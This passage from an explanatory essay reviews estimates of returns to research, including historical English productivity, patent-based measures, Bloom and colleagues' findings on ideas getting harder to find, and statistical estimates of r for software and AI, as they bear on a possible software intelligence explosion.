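Before 1830, Madsen and colleagues had to infer output per worker from wages and land rents. Bouscasse and colleagues instead estimate productivity from wages and population. In the simplest version of their model, with a fixed amount of land:

real wage = constant · A / L^α

L is the number of workers, and α is the percentage by which wages fall when L rises by 1%. The estimate of α is based on the Black Death of 1348, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to technology. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an α of 0.70.

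By 1630, the English population and real wages had both returned almost exactly to their levels of 1300. Productivity therefore can't have risen much in between. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population rose together, which is possible in this model only if productivity grows.

Their main model adds capital and lets land become less important after 1760. It puts productivity growth per decade at zero before 1600 (95% interval −1% to 1%), 2% from then until the early nineteenth century (1% to 4%), and 5% from 1810 (3% to 8%). The starting date is less certain than these figures suggest. In the simpler model, there is a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

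Other methods give very different estimates. The economic historian Gregory Clark calculated productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital. Even after he corrected an error in an earlier version, his series implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Their series is closer to separate estimates for farming, but the large gap between the two estimates of A limits what anyone can infer about β.

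The timing of the change is more informative. Around 1600, England had about the same productivity as in 1250 and no more people than in 1300, yet productivity began to grow. If English population is the measure of research effort, no fixed values of θ, λ and β can produce this result. Either research became more productive, a larger share of people took part in it, or England began to use more ideas from abroad. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest printing, rising literacy, the Reformation and expanding trade as possible causes.

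This doesn't rule out the very slow earlier growth in Kremer's model. World population grew by about 0.6% per decade between 1200 and 1500. With an α of 0.70, that implies productivity growth of 0.4% per decade, which is too small to distinguish from zero in the English data.

The size of the later acceleration depends heavily on the treatment of land. If land's importance is assumed to stay constant, productivity growth rises from 3% to 16% per decade, instead of from 2% to 5%. In either case, growth sped up as technology improved. Rising research effort or more productive research must therefore have more than offset any increase in the difficulty of finding ideas, but the productivity series alone can't show how large that increase was.

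### Breakthrough patents in the United States

A simple count of patents gives a trivial invention the same weight as the telephone. Researchers often weight patents by how many later patents cite them, but the US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had only ten by March 2018.

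Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the texts of more than nine million US patents granted between 1840 and 2010 instead of using citations. They gave more weight to words that were rare in earlier patents. For example, "alternating current" gets a high weight in Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent because the phrase was not yet common. They considered a patent important if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones. To measure this, they divided its similarity to patents from the next ten years by its similarity to those from the previous five.

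They then subtracted the average importance for each year, to remove the effects of changing language, and classed the top 10% of all patents as breakthroughs. Breakthroughs per head peaked from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 onwards. Total patents per head, by contrast, were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, fell until 1980 and then rose sharply.

To check their measure of patent importance, Kelly and colleagues compiled a list of about 250 historically significant patents. On average, these ranked above 78% of all patents on their measure, compared with 75% when ranked by citations. However, their measure placed pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. A one-standard-deviation rise in their index of breakthrough patents was associated with 0.5% to 2% higher annual productivity growth over the following decade. This suggests that breakthroughs are a better measure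 of new ideas than raw patent counts.

The three waves are hard to explain with a smooth decline in research productivity. But no new wave came between 1935 and 1985, even though the number of scientists and engineers grew rapidly. This suggests that β is above zero, or that θ changed a lot as new fields opened up. The index can't measure β, because subtracting each year's average also removes any general rise or fall in the quality of patents. The latest wave may also partly reflect changes in patenting. Kelly and colleagues note that when more inventors start patenting in a field, as happened with software, earlier patents in that field can appear more influential.

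### Averages across many studies

Separate meta-analyses cover the two exponents. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) found an average φ slightly below 1. Past ideas therefore help researchers find new ones almost in proportion to their number, and β is small but positive. In their 2017 working paper, *The Production of Knowledge*, the confidence interval extended above 1, so a β of zero was still possible.

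Estimates of φ tend to be higher when studies allow for ideas from abroad, and lower when studies cover only rich economies or use regional data. They are also higher when studies use accumulated patents as the stock of ideas, though this may be partly an artefact. If patents grow at a steady rate for any reason, the annual number is a constant fraction of the accumulated total, which pushes the estimate of φ towards 1.

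*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) examined λ, which reflects how strongly researchers duplicate one another's work, and put its average at about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 15%, and doubling the pace takes 32 times as much effort. But Kremer's population data fit only if λ is at least about 1.

Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, which usually means that journals are more likely to publish large and statistically significant effects. If so, the true λ could be below 0.2. Errors in measuring research effort instead make estimates of λ too low. Estimates are higher in studies that use instrumental variables, a method that can correct for such errors. They are also higher in studies that measure effort by labour, and lower in those that measure it by population or include only rich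 countries.

A low λ would matter even if r stayed the same. In the earlier example of self-improving AI software with r at 1.25, lowering λ from 1 to 0.2 would move the singularity from 50 years away to 250.

The two averages don't give a useful value for r, because small differences in φ change r a lot when φ is close to 1. With λ at 0.2, r is 1 if φ is 0.8, 2 if φ is 0.9, and 4 if φ is 0.95.

### From patents to productivity

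Growth models need r for productivity, so even a precise estimate of r for patents would have to be converted. Suppose productivity rises by v% when the accumulated stock of patents rises by 1%. Converting the equation from patents to productivity then leaves λ unchanged, divides β by v and multiplies r by v. If λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.9, r for patents is 2. For productivity, r is 1 if v is 0.5, and 0.5 if v is 0.25.

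Patents are most useful for estimating λ over periods when the law is stable. Researchers can compare regions or industries under the same patent system, so that a national change in fees affects all of them. The estimate still depends on how well they measure research effort and on whether patenting habits change differently across those regions or industries.

Long patent series, combined with productivity data, can also indicate the sign of β. In Britain, patents per worker have been roughly stable since 1890, while output per worker has grown by about 1.5% a year. As the workforce grew, the number of patents rose without speeding up growth, so each patent raised output per worker by a smaller percentage. In the standard idea production function, this means that β is above zero, although Schumpeterian theory explains the same pattern by a growing variety of products.

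Patents can't establish r over several centuries, because v doesn't stay constant. When the 1883 Act nearly tripled applications, the typical application probably represented a smaller improvement than before. Correcting for this would require a separate measure of how much each generation of patents added to productivity.

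## Research effort and productivity growth since the 1930s

Patent counts don't show how much each invention adds to productivity. The estimate of returns used most often in models of AI-driven growth comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which avoids this problem by comparing research spending directly with growth. The paper covers the whole US economy as well as computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. In almost every case, maintaining the same growth rate took more and more research.

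### How the estimate works

The central quantity is research productivity:

research productivity = growth rate of A / research effort

If λ is 1, this equals θ · A^(−β). In Romer's model β is zero, so it stays constant. Bloom and colleagues tested this prediction.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of graduates the budget could have hired, even though some of the money went on equipment and materials. Adjusting spending only for inflation would have biased the test towards finding a fall in research productivity. Wages rise as technology improves, so the same team costs more each year even after inflation, and growth per dollar would fall even if every researcher remained as productive as before.

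For the whole economy, spending covers research and development plus other intellectual property, such as software, books and films. Growth is measured as the average growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower TFP growth accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. At this pace, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

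Research productivity fell unevenly, by a factor of almost five between the 1960s and the 1980s but only by a factor of 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. A single β for the whole period therefore averages over quite different decades.

### Why national figures might mislead

In the late 1990s, Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and others proposed a different explanation for this pattern. Their models, often called second-wave endogenous growth theory, include the Schumpeterian theory that Madsen and colleagues tested on British patents, in which a larger economy spreads its research over more products:

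growth rate of each product's quality = θ · S / N

Suppose the total number of researchers, S, is 1,000 and the number of products, N, is 100, with ten researchers working on each product. If the population doubles and S and N rise to 2,000 and 200, each product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before. Research productivity measured nationally would fall by half, although no researcher's task had become harder.

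If returns are constant within each product, a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers per product also raises growth permanently, whereas in semi-endogenous theory the boost is temporary.

To choose between the two theories, Bloom and colleagues needed data on research into individual products.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses the number of transistors on a chip as A. This number has doubled about every two years since 1971 (Moore's law), which is growth of 35% a year. The paper adds up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of the research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung concerned semiconductors. By 2014, research effort was 18 times its 1971 level. Because the paper treats the growth rate of A as constant, it finds that research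 productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

Other ways of counting semiconductor research give increases in effort from 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold increase, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year. From 1969 to 2009, research on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. If research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the increases are much smaller, between 1.7-fold and 7.3-fold. By this broader measure, research productivity still fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, but rose by 1.3% a year for cotton.

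The number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend after 1970, while the pharmaceutical industry's research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of its original level by 2014. Approvals are a crude measure because they count minor and major drugs equally.

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for cancer and heart disease by comparing years of life saved with the number of scientific publications. In the mid-1980s, each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But research productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field can become easier to find before they become harder to find.

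The last dataset covers publicly traded US companies that reported research spending after 1980. Here A is a firm's sales, market value, number of employees or sales per worker. Across the samples, research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, and fewer than 5% of firms had roughly constant research productivity. This is weaker evidence about ideas, because a firm can increase its sales by taking customers from a rival, and young firms often grow quickly and then slow down for other reasons. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's sales shrank. When Bloom and colleagues relaxed this rule, research productivity still fell by a factor of six to eight over three decades.

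### What the test rules out

The product data contradict the claim that returns stay constant within each product, since research within fixed categories such as corn seeds and chips became less productive. However, each category could contain a growing number of separate products, such as different kinds of chip. The company data partly address this possibility because some versions of the theory treat each firm as one product.

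Another defence of constant returns is that new products sustain growth even though each product runs out of improvements, as when electricity followed steam. In the extreme case, all growth comes from new products, and the right measure of effort is the number of researchers in the whole economy. The 41-fold fall in national research productivity then contradicts constant returns.

Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining gap in their argument. All the extra researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new ones as successfully as before. They consider this unlikely because no existing growth model explains why a growing population would divide its researchers this way.

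Under the rival theory, the effect of automating research would depend on how the number of products changed. If AI multiplied research effort by ten while the number of products stayed the same, each product would improve ten times as fast, and growth would stay at the higher rate because ideas would not get harder to find. If better technology also created more AI researchers, growth would keep accelerating. But if the number of products also rose tenfold, each would receive the same research effort as before, and growth would return to its old rate. A forecast based on this theory would therefore depend on whether the number of products follows the human population or the total research workforce, which can't be inferred from past data if the two grew together.

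### From research productivity to β

If λ is 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of A. For chips, this is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. The table shows β for the main cases, with r calculated as 1/β. The β for the whole economy comes from the 2020 version, and the others from the 2017 working paper.

| Case | Period | Increase in effort | Annual fall in research productivity | β | r |
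|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
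| Firms, by sales | 3 decades | 3.8-fold | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms, by employment | 3 decades | 4.0-fold | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The table gives no β for medicine. Life expectancy tends to rise by a constant number of years each decade, not by a constant percentage, so β would depend on the units.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have a much lower β because β measures that fall relative to growth in A. Under Moore's law, A rose by a factor of several million in 43 years, while TFP rose less than fourfold in 85 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for chips, which are useful almost everywhere, made it worthwhile to keep expanding research despite its falling productivity.

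Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to using exponential growth as the baseline. It argues that chips have become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first and unsurprisingly took about 25 times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues largely accept this as a point about wording, and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection doesn't change the estimate of β, because a β of 0.2 already means that absolute improvements in chips became easier while percentage improvements became harder.

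The choice of λ changes β but hardly affects r. With Sequeira and Neves's average λ of 0.2, β would be about 0.6 and r would still be about 0.32. Dividing average TFP growth of 1.5% by effort growth of 4.3% gives a similar r of 0.35, although more careful statistical methods can give different results.

### The units of productivity

An r of 0.32 applies only when A is measured in the same units as in the original estimate. The US productivity data from 1950 onward come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures output per unit of combined labour and capital. Many growth models, including the one Bloom and colleagues use to explain their method, instead define A as the efficiency of labour alone.

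If labour receives two thirds of income, making labour 1.5% more efficient raises output by 1%. TFP growth of 1.5% a year is therefore equivalent to labour efficiency growth of 2.25% a year. Converting the estimate from TFP to labour efficiency reduces β from 3.1 to about 2.1 and raises r from 0.32 to 0.48. Both versions predict the same income growth, as long as each is used in a model with the matching definition of A.

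The estimate of r also depends on the units of research effort. If wages rise 2% a year faster than prices, research spending adjusted only for inflation grows by about 6.3% a year, and r is about 0.24. Roodman measured effort as a share of output in this way, which helps explain why his β for the same economy was 4.

For chips, the estimate of r depends on measuring A by the number of transistors. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, r would be 2.5 instead of 5. The other ways of counting industry-wide research change r less, giving values between about 4.6 and 7.3.

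### Does TFP measure ideas?

TFP can rise because workers move to more efficient firms, even if no one invents anything, and official statistics may miss some improvements in quality. US productivity also benefits from research done abroad, which the measure of research effort leaves out. Established companies may also do more research mainly to protect their market position, which would lower research productivity even if useful ideas were as easy to find as ever.

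Measurement errors in TFP are unlikely to reverse the result. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have risen 23-fold along with effort, from 1.5% to about 35% a year. No plausible correction to TFP is that large. The results for chips and crops use physical measures of output, so they don't depend on TFP.

Smaller errors in measured productivity growth would still change the estimate of r. If true productivity growth had been 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, the simple ratio of growth rates would give an r of 0.58 instead of 0.35. The evidence that β is above zero is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is 3.1.

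Including foreign research doesn't remove the decline. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) covers 18 rich countries, where the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010. TFP growth stayed at about 1% a year until 2000 and then fell. Even if growth had stayed at about 1%, these figures would imply an r of only about 0.4.

### Research equipment

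Research also requires laboratories, instruments and computers, and their use has grown much faster than the number of researchers since the early 1960s. Bloom and colleagues include spending on them, but convert it into the number of people the money could have hired. This suits their test of constant research productivity, but it doesn't measure how much equipment researchers have.

Dividing by wages assumes that equipment prices rise as fast as wages. Suppose equipment makes up a third of research budgets and its price rises three percentage points a year more slowly than wages. The quantity of equipment then grows three points faster than the calculation assumes, and total effort grows about one point faster, at 5.3% instead of 4.3%. Correcting for this lowers r, the estimated returns to research, from 0.35 to 0.28.

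The correction could go the other way if equipment is a poor substitute for researchers. A second microscope adds little if nobody is free to use it, so when equipment grows much faster than the workforce, effective effort may grow more slowly than spending. Some of the decline in research productivity would then come from a shortage of researchers relative to equipment, and the true β would be lower.

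A single measure of effort can't distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so requires separate data on researchers and equipment, and an estimate of how easily one can replace the other.

### Harder to find, or harder to turn into growth?

Growth per researcher can fall because researchers have fewer ideas or because firms gain less growth from the ideas they have. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, using data on US firms' research, patents and growth.

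They found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased, and that a 1% rise in research input was associated with a steady or increasing percentage rise in patents. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship was fairly stable over four decades. But average firm growth fell once they accounted for patent growth.

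On this evidence, the slowdown comes from something other than firms' own inventions. Suppose a firm's productivity grows by 3% a year, with one percentage point linked to its patents and two to other causes. If the other causes later contribute only one point, growth falls to 2% even though the firm's inventors are doing as well as before. The essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* in Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

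The main weakness of this argument is that it uses patents to count ideas. Patents per researcher could rise because patenting habits changed or because inventions became smaller. The 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* partly addresses this concern by reporting little evidence of a long-term decline, common to all firms, in high-quality patenting. The stable link between patents and growth also counts against the view that patents have become less meaningful.

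Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so ideas per researcher must fall whenever growth per researcher falls. If an idea is instead a patented invention, the number of ideas can rise while each adds a smaller percentage to productivity, so both sets of findings can be correct.

For forecasting, the cause of the decline matters more than what it is called. If weaker competition or slower adoption of new methods caused it, the measured r partly reflects conditions in the US economy at the time, and research effort might have higher returns under different conditions. But the company data cover only recent decades, so they can't explain the decline since the 1930s.

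### Less able researchers

The number of researchers has grown faster than the labour force. If the most talented people become researchers first, later recruits will be less able on average, and research productivity will fall even if ideas don't get harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu call this a transitional effect, because average ability should stop falling once the share of people in research stops rising.

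Bloom and colleagues expected their spending measure to account for this, since less able researchers earn less. But dividing total spending by average pay removes the adjustment. Suppose a research sector grows from 100 people to 400 while their average ability halves. If pay per unit of ability stays the same, average pay also halves and total spending only doubles, matching the doubling of effective research. Dividing that spending by average pay gives a fourfold increase, the same as counting people.

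Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that expanding college education could distort their wage measure. They got similar results when they used national output per person instead of graduates' wages. This check addresses the problem only if pay for a given level of ability has grown in line with output per person.

Ekerdt and Wu used earnings data to estimate the fall in researchers' average ability. They defined researchers as college graduates in science and engineering jobs who mainly do research or development. The share of the labour force in research rose from 0.6% in 1960 to 1.4% in 2017. Researchers who later left for other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher.

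Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49%, and they attribute most of the decline to the expansion of college education. Graduates rose from about 10% to 37% of the labour force, and their earnings became more unequal. In the model, the expansion brings in less able graduates, which widens the spread of ability and therefore of pay.

Removing this effect changes β substantially:

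| | Growth in effective researchers | β | r | Long-run growth if population grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability assumed constant | 2.6% a year | 1.72 | 0.58 | 0.58% |
| Corrected for falling ability | 1.4% a year | 0.93 | 1.08 | 1.08% |

Both rows assume TFP growth of 1.5% a year and a λ of 1. The correction almost doubles r and moves it just above 1.

The choice of effort data affects the corrected r at least as much as the correction for ability does. The same paper describes the increase in researchers as more than sixfold, which over 57 years means growth of at least 3.1% a year, not 2.6%. With 3.1%, the corrected r is about 0.8. Subtracting the same decline in ability from Bloom and colleagues' effort growth of 4.3% raises r only from 0.35 to about 0.5, although the two estimates cover different periods.

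Ekerdt and Wu's model also attributes the whole increase in earnings differences among graduates to the changing mix of abilities. If new technology or changes in pay-setting caused part of the increase, average ability probably fell by less than the model estimates. Ekerdt and Wu checked their result against an earlier study of graduates' wages, which found a similar decline in average ability. This supports the rough size of the education effect, but doesn't show that researchers' ability fell by the same amount.

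In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu put the fall in ability at 52.6% between 1960 and 2021 and added more direct evidence. People who became scientists and engineers had lower test scores in a later generation than in an earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. The gap in citations could also arise because scientists must learn more before they can contribute, so that new inventors produce less even when they are just as able. That would be one way ideas get harder to find.

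## Statistical estimation of returns, with software as the test case

Most of the values of r discussed so far come from dividing one growth rate by another, or from a similar calculation. Erdil and colleagues compared this shortcut with three statistical methods and tried them on US productivity, a chess engine and four other kinds of software. Software makes a good test case because researchers can often measure its efficiency directly, as the computing power a program needs to achieve a given result. The estimate for software also matters most for AI, since self-improving software accelerates only if r is above 1.

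### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. This equals the number of times A doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled over the same period. For example, if an image-recognition program becomes 64 times as efficient in six years, its efficiency has doubled six times. If research effort doubled three times in those years, r is 6/3, or 2.

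The result depends on who counts as a researcher. Here are three ways of measuring effort for the same invented program:

| People counted | At the start | Six years later | Doublings of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in this kind of program | 50 | 12,800 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Everyone in the surrounding field | 2,000 | 64,000 | 5 | 1.2 |
| All machine-learning researchers | 20,000 | 160,000 | 3 | 2 |

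Narrow counts often grow faster because a new field starts with very few specialists. In this example, the choice of count alone moves r from one side of 1 to the other. Specialists do most of the direct work, but they also borrow ideas from the wider field, so neither extreme is clearly right. Bloom and colleagues left the falling price of light out of their study because they could not construct a series covering all the research that contributed to it, including work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

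The measure of A can be just as doubtful. Erdil and colleagues cite one study that puts China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004 at 3.6% a year, and a widely used database that implies a rate near zero. The two sources differ because they use different figures for China's output. A growth rate near zero would make r roughly zero, whatever happened to research effort.

Even with perfect data, the ratio equals r only if A is growing at its long-run rate. A young field can improve much faster than that for years, which makes the ratio higher than r.

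### Three statistical methods

Taking logarithms of the idea production function turns it into an equation that ordinary regression can estimate:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I + error

This method uses the ups and downs of each series as well as its average growth. But it takes the logarithm of the growth in A, which is undefined when growth is zero or negative, so it works only if A rises in every period. US productivity didn't meet this condition, since it fell between 1976 and 1983. Longer periods would avoid such declines, but research effort would then change a lot within each period, which would make the equation less accurate.

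Maximum likelihood estimation can handle declines. Erdil and colleagues add random shocks to the idea production function, much as Roodman did for world output, so that A tends to rise but can also fall. More research increases both expected progress and the scope for good or bad luck. A computer then searches for the parameter values that make the observed history most probable. The estimates can change substantially with the assumed pattern of shocks, so this method needs plenty of data and a realistic model of the shocks.

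An equation with three unknown parameters requires at least four measurements of A, even without shocks. For many kinds of software, only an average rate of improvement over a decade or two is available. Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian estimation in these cases. They start by giving r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, then use the data to narrow that range. A single observation narrows it considerably, but isn't enough to test whether the equation is right.

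### Why two smooth series cannot separate λ from β

US productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, so the simple ratio of the two rates is 0.27. Maximum likelihood gives a similar r of 0.245. The separate estimates of λ (1.33, standard error 0.82) and β (5.42, standard error 2.51) are much less certain.

If both series had grown at exactly constant rates, the data would identify only the ratio of λ to β. They would not even show that research matters, because a model with both exponents set to zero, in which productivity grows at a constant rate, would fit just as well.

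Only departures from the trend can provide more information. If research effort suddenly rose by a third and productivity growth then sped up, that would be evidence that λ is positive. The US data contain little variation of this kind. The correlation between the two series is 0.974, so only about 5% of the variation (one minus the correlation squared) helps to separate the exponents. For this purpose, 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations.

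If research effort had no effect, a relationship at least as strong as the observed one would appear about 13% of the time, so Erdil and colleagues could not reject a λ of zero. They also bootstrapped the estimate, repeating it 100 times on resampled data. Six runs gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slowed progress. When they kept only the runs with a positive λ, the median r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056.

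They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects US productivity at all, and they make a similar criticism of the other cases Bloom and colleagues studied. The seemingly precise r for the US economy therefore depends on assuming that research drives productivity growth. The weak evidence doesn't show that research is ineffective, since a test with so little usable variation would often miss a real effect.

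### The Stockfish chess engine

Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers have updated it frequently since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted its playing strength into efficiency using the known effect of faster computers on how well it plays. A gain of about 99 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's distributed testing platform.

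This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency. Effort and efficiency were much less closely correlated than in the US data. There was also a large jump in efficiency in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues chose a model that allows such jumps, because a model with only small shocks could give biased estimates.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
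|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The standard error implies a 95% interval for r of about 0.53 to 1.12. The best estimate is below the threshold of 1, but the data don't rule out a value slightly above it.

Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4, almost three times the fitted r of 0.83. With the fitted r and the same growth in tests, efficiency would grow by only about 19% a year in the long run. On this estimate, most of the observed growth rate was temporary and would have faded as improvements became harder to find.

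Stockfish also provides better evidence that research effort matters. If λ were zero, a relationship this strong would appear only about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable with a freely estimated λ as with a λ of zero. They chose 80% so that the first part would include the 2020 jump. Otherwise, the comparison would have mostly reflected how well each model handled the jump.

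However, developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Some of the correlation would then arise because developers put in more effort when they expect progress, rather than because their effort produces it. To correct for this, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, but they found nothing suitable.

### Other kinds of software

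For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers on each subject and used the Bayesian method:

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
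| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate rests on especially weak data. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining a paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The estimate for reinforcement learning measures savings in training data rather than computing power.

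The medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning are close to the simple ratios, partly because the starting assumptions make steady growth in both effort and efficiency the typical case. For Stockfish, where detailed data were available, the simple ratio was almost three times too high. A single average growth rate is not enough to check whether the other ratios are wrong by a similar factor.

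### How fast AI software improves

For AI models, A usually means training efficiency. If developers can reach last year's performance with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. This measure leaves out improvements that let a model do something no earlier model could do, however much computing power it used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) focuses instead on the computing power needed to run a trained model, because this determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of hardware can support.

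Published estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. The table includes three that Tadepalli uses and the highest listed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The last column divides each growth rate by the same growth in research effort, about 2.4-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's figure for staff growth at leading AI companies.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
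|---|---|---|
| Training gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| All gains in training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Gains in running open models, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| The full range of software improvements | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Even the individual estimates are imprecise. For example, the 90% interval for how fast the cost of running models falls is 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. The estimate is based on the prices, adjusted for cheaper hardware, of a few models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions.

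### Estimates of r for AI software

In their 2025 essay on the software intelligence explosion, Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models, measuring effort by the number of research papers. Their estimate was higher for language models than for computer vision. They made a separate estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that estimate as 0.95.

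Papers are an imperfect measure of effort because useful ideas cross between fields. For instance, language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision. The data on OpenAI's inputs have a similar flaw because they leave out the academic research that the company also builds on. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise the OpenAI estimate.

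Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest an r of roughly 1 to 4. They start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, giving most weight to computer vision. They then argue that improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better prompting and tools, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. These adjustments are judgements, not statistical estimates, and they broaden the measure of progress without broadening the measure of research effort to match.

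Davidson and Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same earlier estimates. Ho and Whitfill use the same method and source of paper counts as Erdil and colleagues. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

The two estimates of r from September and October 2026 are close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r exactly 1. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth and divides the result by growth in staff.

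| Source | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and computing power | 0.95 | none |
| Eth and Davidson | Several measures | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and computing power | 1 | none |
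| Tadepalli | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals and Tadepalli's is a 95% interval. Eth and Davidson's range is a best guess with no stated probability.

### Computing power, scale and headcounts

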